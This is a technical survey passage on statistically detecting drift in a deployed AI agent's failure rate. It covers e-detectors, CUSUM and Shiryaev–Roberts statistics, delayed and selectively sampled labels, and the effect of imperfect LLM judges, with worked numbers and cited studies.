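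If the failure rate is 5% or lower, no strategy of this kind makes money on average. The bettor's wealth is then an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the bettor decides to stop. It follows that the chance an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. For example, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $10,000. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 1 in 10,000, the expected wealth at stopping would exceed $1, contradicting the bound.

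One e-process that starts at launch is a poor drift detector because it loses most of its value during the months when the agent works well. Shin and colleagues' e-detector instead starts a new e-process, with value 1, before every run. The sum of these e-processes is a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and their maximum is a CUSUM statistic. Without drift, the expected sum is at most the number of runs so far, so the martingale argument for Shiryaev–Roberts applies again, and an alarm threshold of 1/α gives an ARL of at least 1/α.

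The argument requires only that each run, given everything that happened before it, fails with a probability of at most 5%, so the runs can depend on each other and vary in difficulty. The bettor can also change strategy at any time, provided that each bet is placed before the result arrives. Results can be graded instead of pass or fail. For a loss X between 0 and 1 with a normal average of at most 0.05, the bettor can multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(X/0.05 − 1), where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/19, a complete failure doubles the wealth, a complete success multiplies it by 0.947, and a run with half credit multiplies it by 1.47. The scores could also come from prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many model-produced ones.

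A healthy agent can still violate the condition. If a payment tool breaks for a few minutes, the next run's chance of failing is far above 5%. A dozen or so consecutive failures would take the total past 10,000, even though the outage might end within the hour. The alarm would correctly signal a rise in the failure rate, but that rise would not be drift.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose performance varied too much for a fixed baseline. They assumed only that the average points difference per game was at most −1 before any improvement, and they set the ARL at 1,000 games, about twelve seasons. The Shiryaev–Roberts version signaled an improvement on 10 March 2015, in the season after the star player LeBron James returned. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, did not signal until February 2016. A CUSUM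 would normally use a lower threshold, but calculating it requires knowing the distribution of normal results. When that distribution is unknown, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which never signals later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

### How often, or whether ever

A minimum ARL limits how often false alarms occur on average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) objects that this still allows false alarms to bunch at the start. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at run 1 with probability one half, and otherwise at run 20,000, has an ARL of about 10,000 but is useless. The paper therefore adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time.

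E-detectors already limit the chance of a false alarm within a given number of runs. Their expected value after n runs is at most n, so the chance of a false alarm within the first n runs is at most n divided by the threshold. To keep that chance at or below 5% for the first year, or 365,000 runs, a team can set the threshold at 7.3 million. The detection delay after the error rate rises to 10% is then about 765 runs.

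A stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues obtain it by giving the bettor less and less new money, so that the total over all time is at most $1. Suppose the bettor receives 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars before run k, which adds up to $1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the bettor has $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%. But later bets start with less money, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between launch and the change, and the worst-case delay has no upper limit. After a rise to 10%, the delay is about 810 runs if the change comes at run 1,000 and 1,260 if it comes at run 100,000.

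*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) places these guarantees in two strands of research and notes that the stricter one often leads to longer delays. The ARL suits a monitor that the team resets after each alarm and keeps running for years, accepting occasional false alarms. Most work on change-point detection uses it, including that of Shin and colleagues. A limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm suits a single expensive decision, such as whether to withdraw a particular version of the agent. If the team replaces the version every few weeks, the logarithm stays small, but the 5% limit applies to each version separately.

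### Ignoring harmless changes

Small rises in the failure rate may not be worth investigating. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the team sets in advance. The test tracks the running risk, the error rate averaged over all runs since monitoring began. It computes an upper confidence bound on the baseline error rate from the calibration set, and a lower confidence bound on the running risk from the live runs. The lower bound remains valid however often the team checks it. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which is split equally between errors in the baseline estimate and errors in the live estimate.

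The method explicitly allows for error in the estimated baseline, and this allowance can be large. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 calibration points, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate, which is half the 5-point tolerance. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses were much tighter than those that don't, and led to earlier alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested whether the method separates harmful changes from harmless ones. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50. Only shifting the digit within the image, a change people hardly notice, consistently did serious harm. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that looked for any change in the images could justifiably have raised an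 alarm in all these cases.

The running risk responds slowly to change because it averages over all past runs. Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 runs at a 5% failure rate, the tolerance is one percentage point, and the failure rate jumps to 10%. After m more runs, the true average is (500 + 0.10m)/(10,000 + m), which doesn't pass 6% until m reaches 2,500. At 1,000 runs a day, the test would need two and a half days to detect the change even if every probability were known exactly, and the confidence bounds add to the delay. The delay grows in proportion to the number of earlier good runs, so after 100,000 of them it would be at least 25 days.

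As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every run, as Lorden did, and accepting a minimum ARL instead of a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector can also include the tolerance. One that treats any failure rate up to 6% as normal and bets on 10% has a delay of about 770 runs after a jump to 10%, however long the agent has been in service. The tolerance adds about 320 runs to the 446-run delay for a baseline of 5%.

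### Detecting changes of any kind

The methods so far need labels and a baseline rate. Conformal test martingales don't need the baseline rate, because they test only whether the order of the observations matters. Each new observation gets a score for how strange it looks, and the method ranks that score among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor can't expect to profit from guessing the next one. Suppose 50 of the first 1,000 runs failed and failures count as strange. The next failure will then rank in about the strangest 5%. If the failure rate doubles, such ranks become twice as common as they should be, and a bettor can expect to profit by betting on them.

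*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives an algorithm that can provide either a minimum ARL or a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, depending on how much money each new bet receives. Without a fixed baseline, runs from after the change gradually enter the comparison group. After 1,000 runs with a 5% failure rate and another 1,000 at 10%, failures make up 7.5% of the total, so new runs fail only 1.33 times as often as the comparison group, rather than twice as often. If the bettor hasn't won enough to raise an alarm by then, further evidence accumulates more slowly.

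Conformal martingales can also use scores computed from inputs or outputs, which need no labels. But they then respond to any change that affects the score, and Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise them for raising alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) addresses part of this problem by weighting the observations when ranking their scores. The weights widen the set of conditions that count as normal, and suitable weights could, for example, allow for an expected change in the mix of inputs.

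For text and images, someone must still choose in advance which score to monitor, and a score based on the length of answers won't reveal a change in their accuracy. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that learns its score from the data as it runs. Before each new observation, it uses the past stream to estimate when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell the later observations from the earlier ones. The classifier then scores the new observation. The bettor gains if this score is higher than the classifier's average score on a calibration set, and loses if it is lower. In the experiments, each bet multiplied the wealth by 1 plus half the difference, and the total followed the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion.

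Comparison with the calibration set protects against false alarms. A classifier can always find some accidental difference between two halves of an unchanged stream, but that difference shouldn't recur in the next observation. This holds only if the classifier has not trained on the calibration set or on the observation it is about to score. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL is at least the threshold in the limit of large calibration sets. In simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, calibration sets of size 30 were enough for ARL targets up to 10,000, and sets of size 10 fell short only at 10,000.

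Given the baseline errors described above, 30 is a surprisingly small calibration set. It was enough partly because each simulated stream drew its own set, so the ARL averages over sets with small and large errors. In one simulation, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the mean of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. If that mean is one standard error too low, the bettor's wealth grows by about 1.4% per observation even though nothing has changed, and it would typically pass 10,000 within several hundred observations. For a team with only one calibration set, 30 scores are therefore enough only if the team can tolerate frequent false alarms, such as the ARL of about 300 typical of the experiments.

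The experiments used three datasets. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In one version of the bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The third dataset consisted of the corrections that rheumatologists made to clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a model update in February 2026.

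Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learned from embeddings (numerical summaries of a text or image) with monitors that used yes/no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the two. They measured the delay only up to the end of each stream, which came at most 300 observations after the change for reviews and birds and at most 150 for clinical notes.

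| Data | Fastest learning monitors | Monitors with a fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | language-model questions, then the ensemble | slower, even with a description of the true change |
| Bird photographs | the ensemble, then language-model questions | slower for white crowns; for yellow bills, one with a description of the true change matched some learning monitors |
| Clinical notes | the ensemble and embeddings | substantially slower |

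On the reviews, monitoring with the language-model questions detected the change only slightly later than a monitor that knew the direction of the change from the data itself. The questions did less well on the clinical notes, where the update altered the whole structure of the drafts, but they gave the hospital's staff a usable explanation. Doctors had to remove unnecessary material less often after the update. On average, questions about such removals applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it.

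The update had therefore improved the scribe, and the monitors raised alarms about that improvement. Such alarms are useful to a hospital whose supplier doesn't announce updates, but someone must examine each one before acting on it. The streams were also simpler than live traffic, because Zhou and colleagues drew the notes at random from the periods before and after the update, which removes any dependence between neighbouring notes. The language-model questions cost a median of $13.59 per stream of at most 250 clinical notes.

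### A change in one slice

An update often affects only some of an agent's work, such as refunds or users of an old app. Suppose it affects a tenth of the runs, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% for those runs but stays at 5% for the rest. The overall failure rate then rises only to 5.5%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.000255 per run, compared with 0.0207 if the rate had risen to 10% for all runs. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this rise would take 9.21/0.000255, or about 36,000 runs, to detect it.

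A team could instead run ten monitors, one for each tenth of the traffic. The monitor on the affected slice needs 446 runs from that slice, which arrive within about 4,460 runs overall. Each monitor can keep its threshold at 10,000 and the overall ARL will still be at least 10,000 runs. This is because each run updates only one slice's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so the sum of all ten still grows by one per run on average, and an alarm in any slice means the sum has reached at least 10,000. Thresholds ten times as high, which would lengthen the delay to about 5,600 runs, would be appropriate if the team had divided a fixed chance of ever having a false alarm equally among the slices.

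However, the first-order formula overstates the benefit. With a threshold of 9.21, the pooled CUSUM has an actual ARL of roughly 40 million runs, far longer than the combined ARL of the ten slice monitors. The table also gives approximate delays for CUSUMs with equal actual ARLs.

| How the team sets the threshold | Delay with one pooled monitor, in runs | Delay with ten slice monitors, in runs overall |
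|---|---|---|
| At 9.21, with the first-order formula | 36,000 | 4,500 |
| For an actual ARL of 10,000 runs | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| For an actual ARL of 100,000 runs | 9,400 | 3,100 |

Slicing saves little more than a day at one false alarm every ten days, and about six days at one every hundred days. For a change that affects all traffic, the pooled monitor is better because it uses every run. A team can combine the two approaches by splitting each new dollar equally between the pooled bettor and the bettor for that run's slice. Halving the stakes adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to each threshold, so detection takes about 34 more runs for a change that affects all traffic and 340 more for a change in one slice.

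The same reasoning applies when the team doesn't know how to divide the traffic. It could slice by task type, client version, language, customer and time of day, and split each new dollar equally among the five schemes. This adds log 5 to the threshold, or about 78 runs from the affected slice, no matter how many slices each scheme has. The main limit is the size of the slices, because one with 1% of the traffic has ten runs a day and would take more than six weeks to reach 446 runs, even if every run is labeled.

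The team must define each slice before it sees the results used to test it. If an engineer notices a cluster of failures among Portuguese-language refunds and then creates a monitor for that slice, the failures that prompted the idea can't count as evidence. The new monitor has to start with the next run and use part of the false-alarm allowance that the team has kept in reserve.

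## Late and scarce labels: calculation and experiment

The delays calculated so far are measured in labeled runs, assuming each label arrives as soon as its run ends. In practice, labels arrive late and only some runs are labeled, so the delay in days can be much longer.

### From labels to days

If every run is labeled immediately, CUSUM needs 446 runs to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, which takes a little under half a day. If each label arrives exactly one week after its run, CUSUM processes the same results a week later, so false alarms are as frequent as before but detection takes about 7.4 days. About 745 runs fail in that time, compared with about 370 at the 5% rate.

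If people label only a random 10% of runs, collecting 446 labels takes about 4.5 days. The average time between false alarms also grows, from 10 days to 100, because the ARL is also counted in labels. If the team still accepts a false alarm every 10 days, it needs an ARL of only 1,000 labels. The log threshold then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, and detection takes 3.3 days.

| Share of runs labeled | Delay at a threshold of 9.21, in days | Time between false alarms at that threshold, in days | Delay with a false alarm every 10 days, in days |
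|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 200 | 6.0 |

These figures come from the first-order formula. With exactly calculated thresholds, a random 10% sample gives a detection delay of about two days at a rate of one false alarm every 100 days, and about one day at a rate of one every 10 days.

Late labels can delay detection more than scarce ones. In the table, same-day verdicts on 5% of runs detect the change in 6.0 days, sooner than week-late verdicts on every run. A team that can pay for either more labels or faster ones should therefore compare how many days each would cut from the detection delay.

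If an agent handles 1,000 runs a day and 10% are labeled, a slice with 1% of the traffic gets one label a day and, at a 5% failure rate, one labeled failure every 20 days. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a window of recent data contains no labeled example of a rare outcome. For the whole agent, a window needs about 920 runs to have a 99% chance of containing a labeled failure, plus another 7,000 if labels arrive a week late. The formula assumes that failures are independent. In a simulation where rare outcomes made up about 8% of the data but came in bursts, 57.6% of 60-item windows contained none, compared with less than 1% if the outcomes had been independent.

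The effect of a label delay also depends on how long the problem lasts. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on changing data, divides the label delay by the length of the drift and tests ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. At a ratio of 2, the behaviour that produced a prediction has completely disappeared before its label arrives. The same can happen with an agent. If a provider ships a bad update and withdraws it after three days, labels that arrive a week late reveal the problem four days after it has ended. The team can still use the alarm to identify which customers to compensate, but rolling back at that point would remove a healthy version.

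### Labels that arrive at random times

Most label lags vary from run to run. Prati and de Faria describe a label's availability by two factors, whether enough time has passed for it to arrive and whether anyone will ever supply it. If neither factor depends on the outcome of the run, the available labels are a fair sample of older runs, and an error rate based on them is out of date but otherwise sound.

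The order in which the monitor processes labels strongly affects how quickly it detects a change. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of seven days, so that some labels arrive within hours and others take weeks. If CUSUM processes labels as they arrive, it mixes old and new runs, and a sudden rise in failures looks gradual. Four days after the change, only 44% of incoming labels are for runs from after the change. About 7.2% of all incoming labels are then failures, and only at this level does the statistic of a CUSUM designed for a 10% failure rate start to rise on average. Detection takes almost seven days.

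The team can do better by recording when each run took place. It can then add up, for every possible change point, the evidence from all labeled runs after that point, regardless of the order in which their labels arrived. The early labels of new runs then count in full, and 446 of them are available after about 2.7 days. The ARL guarantee still holds because each possible change point has its own e-process, as in an e-detector. This takes more bookkeeping because a late label changes the totals for every earlier change point, and the simple CUSUM recursion no longer works.

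### When failures are labeled first

Delays that depend on the outcome are more dangerous. Suppose a customer complains two days after a failed run, and the team records a success after a week without a complaint. Every label on runs from the past week is then a failure, so an estimate from those labels would put the failure rate at 100%.

Processing the labels in order of arrival solves this only while traffic is steady. On an ordinary day, 50 complaints arrive about runs from two days ago and 950 confirmations about runs from a week ago, so the share of failures is the correct 5%. If traffic doubles, 100 complaints arrive alongside 950 confirmations each day for five days. The apparent failure rate rises to 9.5%, and CUSUM would typically raise a false alarm within about half a day. If traffic halves just as the true failure rate doubles, 50 complaints and 950 confirmations still arrive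 each day, so the agent looks normal for five days.

The simplest remedy is to score only runs old enough for their outcomes to be settled, which here means at least seven days old. The estimate is then unbiased, but the team loses the advantage of early complaints.

A faster remedy is to model how long complaints take. Let F be the share of complaints that normally arrive by a given age. A run with a complaint still has a likelihood ratio of 2. One without a complaint has the ratio

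(1 − 0.10F) / (1 − 0.05F),

which is 1 for a run that has just ended and falls towards 0.947 as silence becomes better evidence of success. If complaints take two days on average, with an exponential distribution, this method detects the rise in about 1.5 days. Waiting until 95% of complaints have arrived would take six days before the first new run could count.

F may change. For example, a new complaint button that brings complaints in sooner can look like a rise in failures. Some customers also never complain. If only 60% of failures lead to a complaint, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 3% to 6%, and the first-order delay grows from 446 to about 760 runs even if complaints are instant. A team can check for both problems by reviewing a small random sample of runs without complaints.

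Some teams use a model to estimate the missing labels. Prati and de Faria use the model's calibrated probabilities, which have to be calibrated on the labels that have already arrived. If one outcome is confirmed sooner than the other, this biases the calibration, and the correction is only partial. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that estimates based on a model's confidence usually overstate its performance when the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes.

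### Choosing which runs to label

A team that can label only 100 runs a day may want to focus on runs that look suspicious, such as those with many retries. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily runs look suspicious and 30 of them fail, while the other 900 include 20 failures. If reviewers label 50 runs from each group, they find about 16 failures among the 100 labeled runs, although the agent's overall failure rate is 5%.

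Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias from labeling suspicious runs more often than ordinary ones. It weights each labeled run by one divided by its chance of selection, so a suspicious run with a 50% chance counts as two runs, and an ordinary run with a 1 in 18 chance counts as 18. The weighted total is right on average, but how much it varies depends on how the team divides the labels between suspicious and ordinary runs.

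| Daily labels, suspicious and ordinary runs | Failures among labeled runs | Weight of a suspicious run | Weight of an ordinary run | Standard deviation of the daily estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 (random sample) | 5% | 10 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 50 and 50 | 16% | 2 | 18 | 2.0 points |
| 90 and 10 | 27% | 1.1 | 90 | 4.3 points |

A moderate preference for suspicious runs when choosing which to label helps a little. A strong preference nearly doubles the error, because a single failure among the ordinary runs then counts as 90 failures. A strong preference is also poor at detecting an update that makes the agent fail without visible signs.

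The weights are correct only if the team fixes each run's chance of selection before anyone knows its label. If reviewers record every failure they find but only two thirds of the successes, a 5% failure rate appears as 7.3%. The team can't correct this unless it knows how many successes the reviewers left out.

Weighting also works with the betting methods. When every run had a label, a $1 bet on failure paid $20 if the run failed. If a run has only a 10% chance of being labeled, the fair payout is $200 when a label shows a failure and nothing otherwise. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) uses an e-process of this kind to keep a model's risk below a limit, and proves that it remains valid when the chance of labeling depends on past data and the current input, as long as that chance stays above a minimum. When a random 10% of runs are labeled, the weighted bet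 detects the rise in about 4.7 days, compared with 4.5 for a CUSUM that skips unlabeled runs.

Adaptively selecting items to label has given disappointing results for estimating an average. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) studied a form of prediction-powered inference that gives human labels inverse-probability weights. An earlier version, by Zrnic and Candès, selected items using an equal mix of the model's uncertainty and a constant rate. When Sfyraki and Wang reran it on a post-election survey, a constant rate alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals. They also proved that when a selection rule can't use information about the current item, the best rule converges to the highest constant rate the budget allows.

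In the experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, this rule gave intervals about as narrow as the uncertainty-based method did, and slightly narrower on two of the datasets. A team with a fixed labeling budget can therefore start with a random sample and lose little precision. But the experiments estimated an average that stayed the same, so they don't show which runs to label to detect a change.

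### Labeling more when the evidence grows

The timing of labels can matter more for detecting change than the choice of runs. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents DE-CuSum, a version of CUSUM that skips observations while the evidence points to no change. DE-CuSum lets the running total fall below zero, where CUSUM would reset it to zero. It then leaves runs unlabeled, adding a small fixed amount to the total for each, until the total returns to zero and labeling resumes.

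In the running example, adding 0.00186 to the total for each skipped run keeps the share of labeled runs near 10% while the agent is healthy. When the total is zero, a success lowers it to −0.054, and the team skips about 30 runs. A failure raises it to 0.693, and the team labels every run until the total falls below zero again. After the failure rate rises to 10%, the skipped runs add about half a day to CUSUM's own delay. At a threshold of 9.21, detection takes about one day in total, compared with 4.5 days when the team labels a random 10% of runs, and false alarms are about equally rare.

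Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum's delay exceeds that of full CUSUM by at most a constant, however high the threshold. In simulations with normally distributed data, using half the observations added little delay, and using a quarter delayed detection by about six observations. DE-CuSum was considerably faster than a method that chose which observations to use by coin toss. The review by Xie and colleagues reports a similar result for a Bayesian version, whose delay stayed within 10% of the full method's while the cost of observation fell by more than half. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends the approach to cases where the distribution after the change is unknown.

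This advantage doesn't contradict Sfyraki and Wang's result, because labels can suddenly become more valuable when detecting a change but not when estimating a constant average. But DE-CuSum needs the last label before it can decide whether to request the next one. At 1,000 runs a day, a new run arrives about every 86 seconds, so the method suits automatic tests or reviewers on call, but it can't work as designed with customer outcomes that take a week.

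### Experiments with delayed labels

Few experiments have varied the label delay directly. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay varied it in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), using a classifier that predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition. They built a simulator from survey data and gradually weakened the link between treatment and how much a person's condition interferes with work over 20 steps. Each step covered 500 cases, or about 1.7 days at 300 cases a day. The detector raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell more than five percentage points below its starting value of 78%.

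| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | none within 20 steps |
| One year | none within 20 steps |

Delaying the labels by a fixed time would delay the alarm by the same amount. With a one-month delay, the detector would have raised its alarm at step 24, but the simulation ended when it had labels for only the first few steps. The detector also did not control its false-alarm rate. With instant labels, its alarm started at step 6, stopped for three steps as precision partly recovered, and then returned. So the experiment confirms the effect of a fixed delay but doesn't show how a well-calibrated sequential method would perform.

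Lafrance and colleagues also tried three kinds of monitor that need no labels. None gave a reliable alarm, because the simulated change did not alter the inputs. A team that monitors inputs while it waits for labels would have missed this kind of drift.

Earlier work relied heavily on such signals. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combined six indicators by a form of majority vote. Two of them, including a moving average of the error rate, used labels that arrived after a lag. The other four measured the model's uncertainty or changes in the inputs, and served as early warnings. Xu and Klabjan report that the ensemble beat existing detectors by a large margin on benchmark data. They aimed, however, to keep a classifier accurate by retraining it after each alarm. An early alarm about a harmless change matters little in that setting,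 but it matters much more if engineers have to investigate it.

Faster labels don't always improve the final result. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that chooses between those three responses to drift, normally with a label delay of 800. On one group of data streams, reducing the delay to 200 or zero raised the system's overall score, and a delay of 200 scored higher than zero. On INSECTS, a widely used benchmark, removing the delay lowered the score substantially. The score includes the consequences of each response, so a monitor that detects drift sooner can still score lower if it prompts the wrong response.

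Labels that arrive in batches are easier to handle. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas allows true labels to arrive late and in batches, and its limit on false alarms holds if the team updates the confidence bound only once per batch. They tested it with batches but not with a lag. For the agent, waiting for a batch of 50 adds at most 72 minutes of delay. A supplier that delivers all labels once a week adds three and a half days on average, even if it labels each run on the day it happens.

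### When acting on a result hides the outcome

Some labels never arrive because someone acted on the system's output. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If an updated agent hands its hardest tasks to a person, its recorded failure rate may fall even though it is no more capable than before. Prati and de Faria propose randomly auditing the decisions that would otherwise have no label. Without an audit, the team has no evidence about those cases and can't check any correction for them.

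*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a more complicated example, an algorithm that predicts whether a hospital patient will need to return unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by arranging a follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the return, a correct warning looks like a false one. The hospital sees only the outcome of the option the doctor chose, and the algorithm influenced that choice.

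Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients in 12 settings and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. A CUSUM that ignored the doctors' decisions was the fastest method when the change affected all patients, largely because the algorithm's measured performance had already dropped when doctors began to follow its advice. In other settings, this CUSUM was among the slowest.

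The corrected CUSUM weights each outcome by one divided by the patient's probability of receiving the treatment they got. If doctors choose treatments freely, the hospital must first estimate these probabilities in a separate study. It must also have recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and each patient must have had some chance of either treatment. The more accurate the algorithm, the more likely this last condition is to fail. Randomising treatment makes the probabilities known. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common without randomisation, but slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments.

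The most sensitive corrected method checked whether the algorithm's predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It doesn't need inverse weights, but it works only for systems that output probabilities, and many agents don't.

Human supervision can hide an agent's drift in the same way. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 5%, and supervisors catch and repair half of the failures before customers notice, so the recorded rate is 2.5%. If the true rate rises to 10% and the supervisors become more careful and catch three quarters of the failures, the recorded rate is still 2.5%. A monitor based on customer outcomes would detect nothing, although the supervisors' repairs triple from 25 a day to 75. To measure the agent itself, the team should save each result before anyone changes it and label a random sample of those originals.

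## Experiments with labels produced by models

A model acting as a judge can label all 1,000 runs on the day they happen, but some of its labels are wrong. In the simplest case, the rate of each kind of mistake stays the same from day to day.

### How a judge's mistakes slow detection

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts. Its sensitivity, as used here, is the share of failed runs that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of successful runs that it passes. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes. If the true failure rate is p, the share of runs the judge marks as failures is

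0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this relation and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge overstates any failure rate below 20%. A true rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%.

Before the change, the judge correctly marks 40 of the day's 50 failures, but it also marks about 48 of the 950 successes as failures, so more than half of its failure verdicts are wrong. Because these wrong verdicts add noise and the missed failures weaken the signal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.0207 to 0.0079 per run, and the first-order delay grows from 446 runs to about 1,170.

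| Judge | Measured rate before and after | Delay, in runs |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 5% and 10% | 446 |
| Misses 20% of failures | 4% and 8% | 565 |
| Wrongly fails 5% of successes | 9.75% and 14.5% | 814 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 8.75% and 12.5% | 1,170 |

Marking 5% of successes as failures delays detection more than missing 20% of failures, because successes are 19 times as common as failures. A stricter judge can therefore slow detection. With a judge that catches 90% of failures but marks 10% of successes as failures, detection takes about 1,490 runs.

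Even so, 1,170 runs take only 1.2 days, whereas detection with perfect human labels on a random 10% of runs takes 4.5 days. A judge with constant error rates is therefore a good monitor if the team uses the judge's own normal rate of 8.75% as the baseline. If the team feeds the verdicts to a CUSUM designed for a rise from 5% to 10%, the total climbs even while the agent is healthy, and a false alarm typically comes within a day.

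### When the judge's accuracy depends on the input

The judge's accuracy can change even when the judge and its instructions stay the same, because some runs are harder to grade than others. Suppose users start to send longer requests. The agent still fails on 5% of them, but the judge makes more mistakes on long transcripts and now marks 9% of successful runs as failures, up from 5%. The measured failure rate rises to about 12.5%, as it would if the true failure rate had doubled.

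The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose an update turns 5% of runs from successes into failures, but the errors are so subtle that the judge still passes 95% of these runs, as it did when they were successes. The true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the measured rate stays at 8.75%. The judge's verdicts alone can't reveal either problem, however many runs it grades.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs a similar example that compares two system prompts. A student wants to know whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI system's answers, and uses a judge that scores each answer out of 25. The mode's true effect is an improvement of 1.5 points, but it also shortens the answers, and the judge favors longer ones. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. When a small set of human labels is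 added, the method finds the improvement, even though nobody has specified length as the source of the error.

If the team suspects that the judge's accuracy depends on the kind of run, it can measure accuracy separately for each kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and offers a stratified version for judges whose accuracy varies across outputs. A team could, for example, use one pair of rates for short transcripts and another for long ones. This corrects only for differences that the team has thought of and has enough labels to measure.

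### Monitors that use no true labels

Some monitors do without true labels after launch. Each relies on an assumption about how its substitute for labels behaves when conditions change.

Confidence-based performance estimation uses the probabilities that a model attaches to its own answers. If a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and its confidence is well calibrated, about 100 answers are wrong. The estimate needs no labels as long as the model stays calibrated, but drift can make it miscalibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a related set of label-free signals on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, with artificial drift. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs. Like the label-free monitors that Lafrance and colleagues tried, they missed a change that left the inputs alone. This change altered only which transactions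 were fraudulent, so no label-free method could have caught it. The same problem would arise if a company changed its refund rules and its agent kept applying the old ones.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace calibrated confidence with a weaker requirement. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input, and use labeled data to choose a threshold above which an input is flagged. After launch, the monitor tracks the share of inputs flagged and subtracts the share that was wrongly flagged in the labeled data. This gives a lower bound on the true rate of large errors, which the monitor uses in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in place of a bound computed from true labels.

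When the judge is the flagging model, it flags 8.75% of runs at launch. Successes make up 4.75 percentage points of that, so the lower bound on the failure rate is 4%. After the true failure rate doubles, the judge flags 12.5% of runs, and the bound rises to 12.5% − 4.75% = 7.75%, above the old rate of 5%. The limit on false alarms requires that wrongly flagged runs make up no larger a share of traffic, on average, than they did in the labeled data. The confusing long transcripts violate this condition and cause a false alarm. The subtle failures satisfy it, but the bound stays at 4%, so the method raises no alarm.

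Amoukou and colleagues found in their experiments that the condition held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. One percentage point is small for a model that makes many errors, but it is a fifth of the normal failure rate of the agent in the running example.

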